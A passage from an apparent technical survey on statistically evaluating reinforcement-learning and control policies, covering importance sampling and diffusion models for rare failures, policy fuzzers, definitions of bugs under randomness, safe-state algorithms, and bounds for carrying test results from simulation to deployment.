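To sample failures more often, the evaluator needs to know roughly which situations cause them, but a good policy provides few examples. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) introduced a way to get these examples for learned policies from the many weaker versions that a policy passes through during training, which fail more often. The team used these failures to train a second network to predict how likely a given situation is to cause a failure. They then tested the final policy more often in situations where the network predicted a higher risk of failure, and used importance weights to correct the estimated failure rate for this uneven sampling.

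The method was tested on simulated driving and on controlling a simulated humanoid. Plain sampling could miss a policy's failures entirely. The new method was much faster at both finding failures and estimating how often they happen.

Finding a failure and estimating its probability may not benefit equally from testing dangerous starts more often. Suppose 1% of starts fail with probability 1%, and the rest fail with probability one in a million. An evaluator who tests only the dangerous starts needs about 100 runs on average to find a failure, instead of the 9,900 needed when starts are drawn at their true probabilities. A precise estimate benefits less, because it requires runs from both groups and even the dangerous starts usually lead to safe runs. The variance is lowest when the evaluator samples each start in proportion to its true probability times the square root of its failure probability,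 which here splits the runs about evenly between the groups. A relative error of 10% then takes about 39,000 runs instead of 990,000, or about 25 times fewer.

The method depends on the final policy failing in situations similar to those where earlier, weaker versions failed. If the last phase of training removes the old failures and creates a new one, the predictor will steer the tests away from the new failure. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* uses a mixture of distributions that keeps every scenario possible. This keeps the estimate unbiased, but a possible scenario may still not come up in the tests. A customer also has to get the weaker versions from the vendor. Earlier commercial releases might work if they failed often enough and for related reasons.

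### Generating failures with neural networks

Recent work trains generative models to produce failures. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps until the result resembles the training data. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) train a diffusion model to generate sequences of disturbances. In each round, they simulate the generated sequences, keep those that came closest to failure, and retrain the model on them.

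They tested the diffusion model on five problems, including a simulated lunar lander and the system that keeps an F-16 from flying into the ground. To see what the lander's failures look like, they first ran two billion plain simulations, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core, and found a failure probability of $5.6 \times 10^{-7}$. The diffusion model needed 100,000 simulations for training, after which about 67% of its samples caused a failure.

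Delecki and colleagues also measured coverage, the fraction of real failures that are close to a generated one. On the lander, the diffusion model reached 88%. Adaptive stress testing produced failures more often, in 91% of its samples, but covered only 3% of the real ones because it had converged on a single kind. The cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a simple distribution to the runs closest to failure, found no failures. The diffusion method treats the controller as a black box, so it could be applied to a neural policy, but these results are for hand-written controllers and don't show how well it would handle a neural policy's irregular failures.

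Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, extended the approach to varying starting situations. A car crosses an intersection while noise distorts its measurements of a second vehicle. They trained a separate model for each direction from which the second vehicle can arrive:

| Direction | Plain runs | True failure probability | Generated samples that cause a collision | Coverage |
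|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 707 million | $1.45 \times 10^{-6}$ | 21.3% | 80% |
| West | 50 million | $2.17 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.94% | 43% |
| East | 11 million | $9.25 \times 10^{-5}$ | 1.6% | 78% |
| North | 2.5 million | $7.57 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.48% | 90% |

The gain is very large for the south, where collisions are rarest. For the north, after 90 hours of training, the model makes collisions only about six times more frequent. Wang and colleagues conclude that coverage is high in all four scenarios, but in the west more than half of the real failures had no generated failure nearby. An ordinary evaluator wouldn't notice this, because measuring coverage takes the millions of plain runs that the method is meant to replace.

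Both studies estimate failure probabilities from the plain runs, not from the diffusion model. Using generated samples in importance sampling requires knowing how likely the model was to generate each one. Normalizing flows make this easier because they transform simple random numbers reversibly, which gives an exact probability density for each sample. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) uses mixtures of flows to do importance sampling. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) searches among the flow's simple random numbers, where the failure region has a more regular shape. On several simulated autonomous systems, this matched the true distribution of failures better than searching among the original disturbances.

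Subedi, Reichelt and Williams (2026), in *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, estimate the probability of rare events using a diffusion model in place of the simulator. They guide weighted samples towards the rare event and calculate its probability from the weights. On a toy problem and a climate model, for events with probabilities between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-5}$, this was 9 to 1,413 times faster than plain sampling. An evaluator could try the same with a diffusion model of a policy's environment. This would give the probability of failure under the diffusion model, which may be least accurate for rare events because its training data contain few of them.

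### Stable estimates that miss a type of failure

Evaluators often judge an estimate by how much the weighted results vary, but this check can't detect failures that the sampling never reaches. Arief and colleagues prove this for a system with one normally distributed disturbance that fails if the disturbance is too large in either direction. For example, if such a system fails above 4 and below −3, the true failure probability is 0.138%, almost all of it from the lower side. An evaluator who knows only about the upper side moves the centre of the distribution from 0 to 4. After about 450 runs, they get an estimate of 0.0032% with an apparent relative error of 10%. This is about 44 times too low, and a million more runs would almost certainly not reveal the mistake, because each has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of landing below −3.

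The estimator is still unbiased in this case. An extremely rare run would have a weight large enough to correct the average, but in practice the evaluator will never see that run.

Suppose, similarly, that the cart's policy has a defect that drives it into the wall from one start in 10,000, even without a slide. The true failure probability is then more than 50 times the earlier $1.9 \times 10^{-6}$. Making slides more common doesn't make these starts more common, so 250 runs have a 97.5% chance of missing the defect. If they miss it, the evaluator reports the same estimate and error as before.

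Splitting can miss failures too, because it discards runs that look safe by the chosen measure. If the measure is the distance to the car ahead, splitting may discard runs that would have ended in a collision from the side. Arief and colleagues note that both splitting and the cross-entropy method can underestimate the probability without any warning in the results. Generative models can also miss failures that are rare in their training data. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), collisions with vehicles from the north were so much more frequent that a single model missed collisions from other directions. The team trained separate models instead, which was possible because they already knew how to divide the failures.

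### When an upper bound is valid

A customer who wants a contract to limit the probability of failure needs an upper bound on that probability with a stated confidence level, and most of these methods don't provide one.

| Method | Required from the simulator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain runs | independent restarts | valid upper bound |
| Importance sampling | control of random inputs, their true probabilities | estimate; valid bound if the evaluator can prove a limit on the weights |
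| Multilevel splitting | saved states, a measure of closeness to failure | estimate |
| Adaptive stress testing | control of random inputs, their true probabilities | a likely failing run |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | control of random inputs, a measure of closeness to failure | examples of failures |
| Learning an enlarged failure region (Arief and colleagues) | control of random inputs, their true probabilities | upper bound if more extreme inputs are never safer |

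Choosing test inputs cleverly can reduce the number of runs needed only if the evaluator assumes something about where the policy fails. All possible runs can be divided into a million groups, each with a true probability of one in a million. However the evaluator distributes the tests, at least one group gets no more than a millionth of them on average. If the policy fails only in that group, the tests are at least as likely to miss the failures as the same number of runs from plain sampling. Without any knowledge of the policy, the evaluator therefore still needs about three million runs to support an upper limit of one in a million on the failure probability at 95% confidence.

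If the evaluator can prove that the cart slides at least twice in every failing run, no failing run can have a weight above $6.65 \times 10^{-6}$. Hoeffding's inequality applied to the 250 runs then gives a valid upper bound of $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$ on the failure probability, at 95% confidence. Without that proof, the evaluator must allow for a run that fails without sliding, which would have a weight of 8.2, and the same formula gives a useless bound of 64%.

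For a cart that starts at 3 and a deterministic policy without memory, the evaluator can prove an upper bound on the failure probability with 21 runs. One run has no slides, and each of the other 20 has a single slide at a different step. All 21 are safe, so a failure requires at least two slides. The failure probability is therefore at most $1.9 \times 10^{-6}$, the probability of two or more slides, and this bound has no sampling error. The method works because there are few enough likely combinations of slides to test each one, whereas continuous sensor noise would produce infinitely many combinations.

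Arief and colleagues handle continuous disturbances by assuming that failures are orthogonally monotone, meaning that if a combination of disturbances causes a failure, increasing any of them must cause a failure too. Every safe test therefore proves that all milder combinations are safe. Their method first collects safe and failed tests and trains a neural network to separate them. It then lowers the threshold for predicting a failure until the network classifies as safe only the combinations that the safe tests have proved safe. The predicted failure region now contains every real failure, and the method estimates the probability of this larger region by importance sampling. It finds the most probable points in the different parts of the region and samples around all of them so that it doesn't miss a part.

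With high confidence, the result is at most a chosen percentage below the true failure probability. A poor network makes the bound higher but doesn't invalidate it. The assumption of monotone failures is harder to justify for a learned policy. A driving policy might brake for a large measurement error because the reading is unusual, yet treat a smaller error as a valid reading and hit another car. Checking the assumption for every possible disturbance would require a proof about the policy, which an evaluator who can only query it usually can't provide.

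## Searching for bugs when the same start can end differently

To repair a policy, a developer needs specific situations in which it fails, not only a probability of failure. Fuzzing is a common way to find them. In ordinary software, a fuzzer runs a program on randomly altered inputs until one crashes it. A policy fuzzer alters the start of a run, such as the positions of other cars, and then runs the policy from there. Adaptive stress testing instead controls the random events during the run.

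Policy fuzzers are usually designed for settings where the same start always leads to the same run. In a random environment, the evaluator also has to find out whether a failure would happen again and whether a better policy would have avoided it.

### How a fuzzer finds failing starts

The fuzzer keeps a pool of starts. In each round it picks one, changes it slightly, runs the policy from the changed start and checks whether the run fails. If the run is safe but interesting, the fuzzer adds the changed start to the pool for later rounds.

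Earlier test generators for neural networks, such as DeepTest, identified interesting tests by neuron coverage, the share of the network's neurons that the tests have activated. Measuring this requires access to the network's internals. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) instead uses measures that need only the states and total reward of each run.

One of these measures is sensitivity. The fuzzer runs the policy from a start and from a slightly shifted copy of it, and divides the difference in reward by the size of the shift. It then picks starts from the pool in proportion to their sensitivity. Another measure is density, which estimates how closely a run resembles earlier ones:

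$$p(s_0)\prod_{t}\frac{p(s_t,s_{t+1})}{p(s_t)}$$

$s_t$ is the state at step $t$. Two statistical models, fitted to earlier runs, estimate the densities of single states and of pairs of successive states. Pairs are enough because of the Markov property. The fuzzer keeps a changed start if its run has a low density or earns less reward than the run from the original start. Evaluating one run takes 0.25 seconds regardless of how many runs the fuzzer has processed, while comparing it with 1,000 stored runs takes 54 seconds.

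Pang and colleagues count only crashes as failures, because a policy can recover from a bad decision. Tests of image classifiers, by contrast, often count any inconsistent answer as an error. The team forced a policy in the driving simulator CARLA to steer hard left or right at random moments. Doing this in 1% of frames caused no collisions in 1,000 runs, and doing it in half of the frames caused collisions in only 11.5% of runs. MDPFuzz found 164 collisions by changing only the start. Across five policies for driving, aircraft collision avoidance and games, it found 598 crashing runs, with 12 hours of fuzzing per policy.

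*Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes how CureFuzz, a later fuzzer, measures novelty with two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights. The second learns to imitate the first network's outputs on the states the policy visits. It imitates them accurately only near states it has seen, so a large error marks a new situation.

### Repeating the MDPFuzz experiments

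Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found that the density measure did not help. They first identified serious errors in the original code. In a task where several agents must move to landmarks without colliding, the code stored the final state of each run in the pool instead of the starting state, so later runs could begin after a collision or at the finish. With this error, MDPFuzz did better on that task than a simpler version without the density measure, as Pang and colleagues had reported. After the corrections, the simpler version found more failures in three of the four tasks.

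The team then reimplemented both versions from the published description and ran them on seven tasks, with 5,000 tests per search. The simpler version found 175% more failures in ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision avoidance task, 33% more in CARLA, and at least as many in the other five. Calculating the density also more than doubled the running time in every task except CARLA, where the simulation is slow. The team tried 20 combinations of the method's two main parameters, and the density calculation was not worth the extra computation with any of them.

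Both fuzzers found more failures than testing random starts did in six of the seven tasks. In the seventh, Lunar Lander, where about 0.5% of starts fail, they did no better than random testing. A grid of four million starts showed that failures in Lunar Lander cluster in certain regions, so small changes to promising starts should have helped.

Novelty may still help an evaluator find different kinds of problems. He et al. removed the novelty measure from their fuzzer, which looks for starts where the policy earns too little reward. The number of separate regions in which it found such starts fell from 81 to 39 in Cart Pole, a pole-balancing task, and from 467 to 343 in Acrobot, where the policy swings up a two-part pendulum.

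The replication also had to deal with chance, because two of the four original tasks are random. Mazouni and Gotlieb fixed the random seed where they could, so that each start always led to the same run, but CARLA doesn't allow full control of its randomness. In Lunar Lander, fixing the seed meant every test used the same landscape. They ran the Cart Pole tests with Gimitest, a tool for testing reinforcement-learning policies.

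### What chance does to the search

Suppose a fuzzer runs the cart on the slippery floor from 10,000 different starts between 2 and 3. About 169 runs fail. If the developer reruns each of these 169 starts once, about three fail again. The 169 starts are no more dangerous than the others, because every start has a 1.69% chance of failure.

Chance also makes the sensitivity score misleading. Suppose the reward is 1 for a safe run and 0 for a failed one, and the fuzzer shifts each start by 0.01. Without slides, every run is safe and every start has a sensitivity of 0. With slides, the two runs end differently in 3.3% of cases, and the start then gets a sensitivity of 1/0.01 = 100. MDPFuzz picks starts in proportion to this score, so it would at first pick only those 3.3%, even though they differ from the rest only because one of their two runs failed by chance. Averaging 100 runs per start would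 reduce the noise, but the fuzzer could then try only a hundredth as many starts in the same time.

Keeping starts that lower the reward has a similar problem. If rewards vary continuously from run to run, a second run from the same start has a 50% chance of earning less, so the fuzzer would keep many changes that make no difference. The novelty measures also respond to a slide, because it takes the cart to a position that few earlier runs reached, even if the policy does nothing unusual there.

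With enough time, the developer could solve these problems by repeating the runs, but that wouldn't show whether the policy is to blame. Every policy for this cart fails sometimes, even one that never moves it, so the developer needs to know which failures a better policy would avoid.

### When a failure counts as a bug

Pang and colleagues address this by requiring that an ideal policy could avoid a crash from every start they test. They keep the changes within the environment's permitted range and use its validity checks where it has them.

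In 2022, Steinmetz and colleagues defined bugs for planning problems without chance. A state is a bug if the policy's cost from there is higher than the lowest possible cost. This includes states from which the policy never reaches the goal although some plan would. A state from which no plan reaches the goal is not a bug.

Calculating the lowest possible cost is often infeasible, which is a common reason for training a policy. But one better alternative is enough to prove a bug. *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann) takes its alternatives from the many intermediate versions of the policy that training produces. It selects 20 of these and runs up to five from each state under test, starting with those that have exposed the most bugs per run so far.

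The method can also combine the alternatives. If one finds a low-cost path to some state and another finds a low-cost path from there to the goal, the joint path can prove a bug even if neither alternative beats the tested policy alone. The method stores the lowest cost found from each state and uses it to update the costs of the states that lead there.

The benefit varied widely between the ten planning domains. In Blocksworld, the best earlier method proved that 48% of the states from which the policy failed to reach the goal were bugs. Policy comparison proved 35%, and combining the two proved 75%. In the puzzle game Sokoban, policy comparison proved only 6%, compared with 73% for the earlier method, and combining them added nothing. Policy comparison can't reveal a weakness that all the versions share.

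When chance affects the outcome, one better run doesn't prove that a policy has a bug. Suppose an evaluator compares the cart's policy with an exact copy of itself, using one run of each from 10,000 starts. In about 166 cases the original fails and the copy doesn't, so the evaluator would count about 166 bugs. The definition of a bug therefore has to change. The evaluator can make the runs repeatable, require an alternative that is safe whatever happens, or require one that does better on average.

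### Fixing the random key

Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, define a test case as a start state plus a key, a number that determines every random event in the simulator. They also make stochastic policies always take the most likely action, so a test gives the same result each time. For example, a key might make the cart slide in steps 3 and 9. The policy fails every time it runs with that key, so the developer can replay the failure.

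The team wanted tests useful for any policy, so they ran each candidate test on 15 strong policies. They counted a test as solvable if at least one of the 15 passed, and rated its difficulty by the share that failed. They also sorted the tests by how the policies behaved and kept only the hardest in each category.

In four simplified Atari games, they compared these tests, chosen using several policies, with tests chosen because a single policy had failed them. They generated the candidates with MDPFuzz and ran both sets on 20 other policies. In Breakout, the 20 policies failed 24% of the time on tests chosen with one policy, and choosing with 15 policies raised this by about 17 percentage points. Adding more policies to the selection helped less and less, while the work required grew in proportion to their number.

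The solvability check removed many tests. Of the failures found with a single policy, 89% were confirmed as avoidable in Seaquest but only 38% in Space Invaders. The rest may also be avoidable, since a failure is confirmed only if one of the other available policies passes the same test. But many of the reported failures may have come from situations in which no policy could pass.

A fixed key can make a sensible decision look like a bug. Suppose a policy takes the left of two routes to a dock and fails in 1% of runs, while an alternative takes the right route and fails in 5%. The left route fails under about 100 of 10,000 random keys. If the two routes fail independently, the right route works under about 95 of those keys. The developer gets about 95 repeatable tests in which the policy fails and the alternative succeeds, although switching to the right route would cause five times as many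 failures overall. The alternative succeeds in these tests because of their particular keys, and neither policy has that information when it chooses a route.

Running both policies under all 10,000 keys gives the correct comparison, about 100 failures against 500. A key is useful for replaying a failure, but a single key isn't enough to decide whether a different policy would be better.

### Requiring safety under every outcome

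*Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition of a bug, one that bad luck alone can't explain. It treats random outcomes as non-determinism, which means it considers which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. A state is safe if some policy avoids failure from it under every possible outcome. If the tested policy can fail from a safe state, that state is a bug.

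Under this definition, one run can contain many bugs. If a car accelerates towards a wall, the state at the corner it turned 27 steps earlier is also a bug, because a better policy could still have avoided the crash. Jain and colleagues therefore look for the decision responsible, which they call a fault. A fault is a state and the policy's action in it, where the state is safe but the action has at least one unsafe outcome.

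Their procedure needs a formal model of the environment but only queries the policy. A fuzzer first looks for failing runs, choosing the outcomes itself and preferring those that seem closer to failure. Choosing outcomes this way found many more failing runs than drawing them at random, though no version found any in Blocksworld. A search algorithm then goes backwards through each failing run and determines which states were safe.

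The algorithm found at least one fault in 86% of the failing runs, and in almost all of these it found exactly one. A run that starts in a safe state and fails must contain a fault, because some decision has to move it from a safe state to an unsafe one. In the remaining 14%, either the run started in an unsafe state or the algorithm ran out of time or memory.

Safety here means only avoiding failure, so the alternative policy doesn't have to reach the goal. The algorithm often proves a state safe by finding a loop that the alternative can repeat forever. Some reported faults may therefore be decisions that every useful policy has to make, so someone still has to judge which ones need repair.

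The definition doesn't work for the cart. Three slides in a row take it from any start between 2 and 3 to the wall, even if the policy always chooses to stay still. No start is safe, so the procedure never reports a bug or a fault, even for a policy that drives straight into the wall. Like any worst-case method, it doesn't account for the probability of three slides in three steps, which is only one in a million.

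An evaluator could make it usable by limiting the number of slides. Suppose the model allows at most two slides per run and tracks the count as part of the state. A cart above 2 is then safe, because it can stand still and survive both slides. The tested policy's first move is a fault, because it takes the cart to 2 or closer, where two slides are fatal. The model excludes runs with three or more slides, but these make up only 0.10% of all 20-step runs. For a realistic environment, the evaluator would have to choose a similar limit and calculate how often real runs exceed it.

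### Deciding which states are safe

TarjanSafe, the search algorithm that Jain and colleagues found most effective, explores the model from the state in question. It tries an action and checks every possible outcome. If any outcome is unsafe, it tries another action, and if no action is left, it marks the state as unsafe. It provisionally accepts an outcome that leads back to a state it is still examining, because a loop without failures can continue forever. It confirms that the states in such a loop are safe only after it has checked everything they can reach.

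*Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) shows that this can take exponential time. The algorithm can't store a positive result for a state while the loop is unresolved, so it may examine the same state again for every path that leads to it. In the paper's example, a model with $d$ layers has only $2d+2$ states but $2^d$ paths, so a model with 20 layers has 42 states and more than a million paths.

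TarjanSafe was compared with two alternatives, Prop-U and improved policy iteration (iPI). Prop-U works backwards from the failed states, marking a state as unsafe once every action available there can lead to an unsafe state. iPI starts with some policy and looks for unsafe states that the policy can reach. It changes the policy's action where another one might be safe, marks a state as unsafe if it has no such action left, and repeats the check. Every unsuccessful round marks at least one more state, so the number of rounds can't exceed the number of states.

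| Algorithm | Best case, if a safe policy exists | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| TarjanSafe | states reachable under the smallest safe policy | at least $2^m$ |
| Prop-U | number of failed states | $bm$ |
| iPI | states reachable under the smallest safe policy | $bmn$ |

Here $n$ is the number of states, $m$ is the number of actions (counted separately for each state), and $b$ is the largest number of outcomes an action can have. The entries show how the running time grows, ignoring constant factors.

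Prop-U has the best worst case, but it ran out of memory on the benchmarks because there are too many failed states to list. TarjanSafe and iPI were about equally fast on the earlier problems, some of which had 80 whole-number variables, and the iPI variants solved almost all of them within a second. Schmalz and Jain then added a version of the game Flappy Bird in which each move may or may not carry the bird forward. When a safe policy existed, iPI scaled exponentially better. Starting iPI from the learned policy's own preferences didn't speed it up.

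Knowing quickly whether a state is safe helps only if the model contains safe states. If every action carries some small risk, the evaluator has to compare probabilities.

### Training a challenger

Delta, a tool by He and colleagues, compares the tested policy with a challenger trained on the policy's own test runs. It first runs CureFuzz for two hours to look for crashes and records every state, action and reward. It then trains the challenger on these records, without any new runs. A customer can do this without the vendor's weights or saved versions, as long as the environment reveals its states and rewards.

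In the next phase, another fuzzer runs both policies from the same starts and reports a bug wherever the challenger earns more. It prioritizes starts where the challenger earned much more, where the two policies visited different states, or where the tested policy reached unfamiliar states. The main experiments assume that the policy and the environment are deterministic, so one run of each policy is enough to prove that a better alternative exists.

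The team tested Delta on five simulated control tasks, using three training methods for the challenger. The best method, BCQ, keeps the challenger's actions close to those in the recorded data. With it, Delta reported an average of 2,518 bugs per task in two hours. This was on average 50% more than the best of three crash fuzzers, which used the same challenger to judge their tests. In the Hopper task, where a one-legged robot hops forward, Delta reported 1,739 bugs, compared with 815 for CureFuzz and 674 for MDPFuzz.

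It is hard to tell from these numbers how serious the bugs are. The evaluator can set a minimum difference in reward for a bug to count, but the published experiments set it to zero, so any advantage for the challenger counted. In Hopper, the tested policy earned 3,162 on average and the BCQ challengers 3,204, about 1% more. If two equally good policies hop slightly differently, each may earn more than the other from about half of the starts, and the tool would report a bug at every start where the challenger earns more.

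Using the bugs to improve the policy is a better test of whether they are useful. He and colleagues continued training each policy on the runs in which the challenger had done better. The walking robot in the Walker2D task then crashed 6 times instead of 252 from the starts that had previously caused crashes. A new search with CureFuzz still found 105 crashes, a drop of 58% rather than the 98% measured on the old starts. For Hopper, the new search found 106 crashes instead of 154. This training requires access to the policy's weights, but a customer without them could consider using the challenger itself.

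### Comparing repeated runs

For random environments, He et al. run each policy five times from every start and apply a one-sided Mann–Whitney test. The test compares each run of the challenger with each run of the tested policy, which gives 25 pairs. If no two rewards are equal, the challenger must earn the higher reward in at least 21 pairs for the result to be significant at the 5% level.

They tried this on Hopper with random gusts of wind. Delta reported an average of 88 bugs in two hours, and the three crash fuzzers reported between 25 and 32. The drop from 1,739 bugs without wind is partly because each start needs ten runs, and partly because the test misses small differences. If the rewards are normally distributed, the challenger has to be better by nearly two standard deviations for the test to have an 80% chance of reporting a bug.

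Five runs of each policy are too few to reveal a difference in rare failures. Suppose an alternative policy halves the cart's distance to 2 at each step, instead of its distance to 1. Like a policy that never moves the cart, it fails only at the third slide, in 0.10% of 20-step runs, compared with 1.69% for the original policy. If each run is recorded only as "safe" or "failed", an exact test needs at least four failures of the original policy and none of the alternative to show a difference. The probability of that is about one in 2.5 million.

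The number of runs needed follows from the two failure probabilities, $p_1$ and $p_2$. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each policy needs about

$$n \approx (1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = 7.85\times\frac{0.0166+0.0010}{0.0159^2}\approx 550$$

runs. In 550 runs the original policy fails about nine times, and the alternative probably once or not at all. Doing this separately for 10,000 starts would take 11 million runs.

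Running both policies with the same keys only reduces the number of pairs an evaluator needs from 550 to about 500. The slides then happen in the same steps for both policies, so the alternative never fails in a run where the original survives. But the comparison still requires several runs in which only the original fails, and those make up just 1.59% of the total.

### False reports

Testing many starts also produces false bug reports by chance. If the challenger and the tested policy are equally good from each of 10,000 starts, a test at the 5% level will still report bugs at about 500 of them.

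Chance alone could produce Delta's 88 bug reports in Hopper with wind if it tried about 1,850 starts with no real difference. But the other three fuzzers used the same test and ran for the same amount of time. If all four tried about the same number of starts, each should have a similar number of false reports. That number can't be much above 25, the lowest total among the four, so most of Delta's 88 would be real.

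A Bonferroni correction for 10,000 tests would lower the threshold from 5% to 0.0005%. Five runs each cannot meet that threshold, because even the challenger winning all 25 pairs has a 1 in 252 (0.4%) probability by chance alone. At least 11 runs each would be needed.

Repeating the test with new runs only for the reported starts takes less computation. Of 500 false reports, about 25 pass a second test and about one passes a third. Each repetition also discards some real bugs. If a test detects a real difference 80% of the time, 64% of the real bugs pass two tests and 51% pass three.

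A developer who only wants to know which of the two cart policies is better doesn't have to test each start separately. About 550 runs of each policy, spread over all the starts, are enough to tell, but they don't show where the weaker policy goes wrong.

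## Carrying a result from the tests to deployment

Every bound calculated from sampled runs describes the environment that produced those runs. If the cart slides in 1% of steps on the test floor but in 2% on the customer's, its failure probability over 20 steps rises from 1.69% to 5.99%. To apply a test result elsewhere, the evaluator has to know how much the two environments can differ.

### The transfer bound

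The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For the two floors, it is 0.01 in every state. Let $\eta$ be the largest total variation distance, over all states, between the next-state distributions of the test environment and the real one.

Imagine one cart in each environment, with the same policy and the same start. While both are in the same state, their next-state distributions overlap by at least $1-\eta$. Their random outcomes can therefore be linked so that both carts move to the same next state with at least that probability. After $T$ steps, they are still together with probability at least $(1-\eta)^T$, and in that case either both have failed or neither has. It follows that

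$$|p_{\text{real}} - p_{\text{test}}| \;\le\; 1-(1-\eta)^T \;\le\; T\eta$$

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) proves the first inequality by tracking how much the two state distributions overlap after each step. The linear form $T\eta$ is simpler, and *RECREG* uses a version of it to bound the probability of reaching unsafe states. The linear bound gives no information once $T$ reaches $1/\eta$, which is 100 steps for the two floors.

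Over 20 steps, the first form allows the cart's failure probability to rise by up to $1-0.99^{20}$, or 18.2 percentage points. The actual rise is 4.3 points. If 17 of 1,000 test runs fail, the evaluator can add 18.2 points to the upper bound of 2.54% and claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure probability on the customer's floor is at most about 21%.

The linear form also gives the accuracy a simulator needs. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires the per-step distance to be at most the permitted error divided by the number of steps. To keep the error in the cart's failure probability within one percentage point over 20 steps, the simulated slide probability must be within 0.05 points of the real one. Measuring the real slide probability that precisely takes about 150,000 real steps, or 7,600 runs. Counting the failures in those runs would give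 the failure probability to within about 0.3 points without a simulator.

### Why the bound is loose

The bound counts the first difference between the two carts as a failure. On the slippery floor, the first extra slide usually leaves the cart close to the wall, and the cart fails only if it slides again.

In other cases the bound is exact. Suppose the cart starts within 1 of the wall, never slides in the test and slides in 1% of real steps. Its failure probability over 20 steps is 0 in the test and 18.2% in reality. Lobel and Parr use a similar example with two states to show that their bound on expected reward can't be improved without further knowledge.

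Knowing where the environments differ can tighten the bound. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses a version that averages the mismatch over the states the policy visits. Suppose the customer's floor is more slippery only within 1 unit of the wall. The cart spends an average of 1.69 of its 20 steps there, so its failure probability can rise by at most 1.69 × 0.01, or 1.7 percentage points. The actual rise is 1.5 points.

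Knowing what kind of change is possible helps even more. If only the slide probability can change, and it never exceeds 2%, the interval MDP's bound of 5.99% applies.

Total variation has another weakness when states are continuous. If every real move is a millimetre longer than the simulated one and there is no other noise, the two carts never reach exactly the same position. Then $\eta$ is 1 and the bound is 100%, although the carts behave almost identically. Lobel and Parr mention bounds for this case that rely on Lipschitz constants, but an evaluator without the weights would need to get those constants from someone else.

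### Certifying only a declared range

A more practical approach is to test a policy under a range of conditions and certify it only for that range, as GS and colleagues do with their grid of noise levels. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) makes the range part of the design problem by searching for the largest operating region in which a policy meets every safety constraint under all permitted disturbances, such as sensor noise and actuator faults.

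The cart meets the customer's 2% limit as long as it slides in no more than about 1.09% of steps. This condition is useful only if the customer can measure how slippery the floor is. For real robots, the range of conditions also has to be small enough to test. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) varies the camera viewpoint, table height and object position within a total budget of 100 trials.

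### The worst case over a set of environments

Distributional robustness means judging a policy by its worst result across a set of possible environments, instead of by its result in the single tested one. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how to train policies this way so that they still work when the real environment differs from the nominal one. An evaluator can apply the same idea to a finished policy by letting an adversary choose the environment from the set, as in an interval MDP.

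The worst-case failure probability depends largely on the choice of set. If the set contains every environment within 0.01 of the tested floor in total variation, the adversary can move 1% of the probability straight to the wall at each step. The worst-case failure probability is then 19.6%, only slightly below the 19.9% from the transfer bound. If the set contains only floors with a slide probability of up to 2%, the worst case is again 5.99%.

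The set may also leave open how random events depend on each other. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) bounds the probability of a violation using limits on the probabilities of individual events, such as a tool failing. Suppose the evaluator knows that the cart slides with probability 0.01 in each of 20 steps, but not whether the slides are independent. The failure probability could then be as high as 10%, because in the worst case slides always come in pairs.

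If the customer has many sites, the evaluator can sample the sites themselves. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) trains a policy on some sampled environments and tests it on others. It uses runs in each test environment to learn an interval MDP, then combines the results into one guarantee for an unseen environment from the same distribution, allowing for errors in the learned models. As a rough guide, if 59 randomly chosen warehouses all meet a limit, the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of warehouses do, provided the verdict for each one is correct. Running the cart a thousand more times in the same 59 warehouses wouldn't let the evaluator claim a higher percentage. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) makes the same point about robot hands, where a claim about unseen objects depends on how many objects were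 tested rather than how many trials were run.

### Correcting a simulator with a few real runs

Real runs are expensive and simulated runs are biased. Prediction-powered inference combines them. The evaluator runs $n$ situations both in reality and in the simulator, with real scores $Y_i$ and simulated scores $f_i$, and simulates $N$ further situations with scores $f'_j$. The estimate of the real average is

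$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f'_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

The first term is the estimate from the simulator, and the second, called the rectifier, corrects its bias. The combined estimate is right on average however poor the simulator is, but a poor simulator makes it less precise.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested this on a robot arm. One policy had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate, and the team tested it on about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, with partial credit such as 0.5 for a successful grasp. For 60 objects tested both ways, the average score was 0.246 in reality and 0.188 in the simulator, a difference of 0.058. Adding this difference to 0.174, the average for 700 further simulated objects, gives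 a corrected estimate of 0.232.

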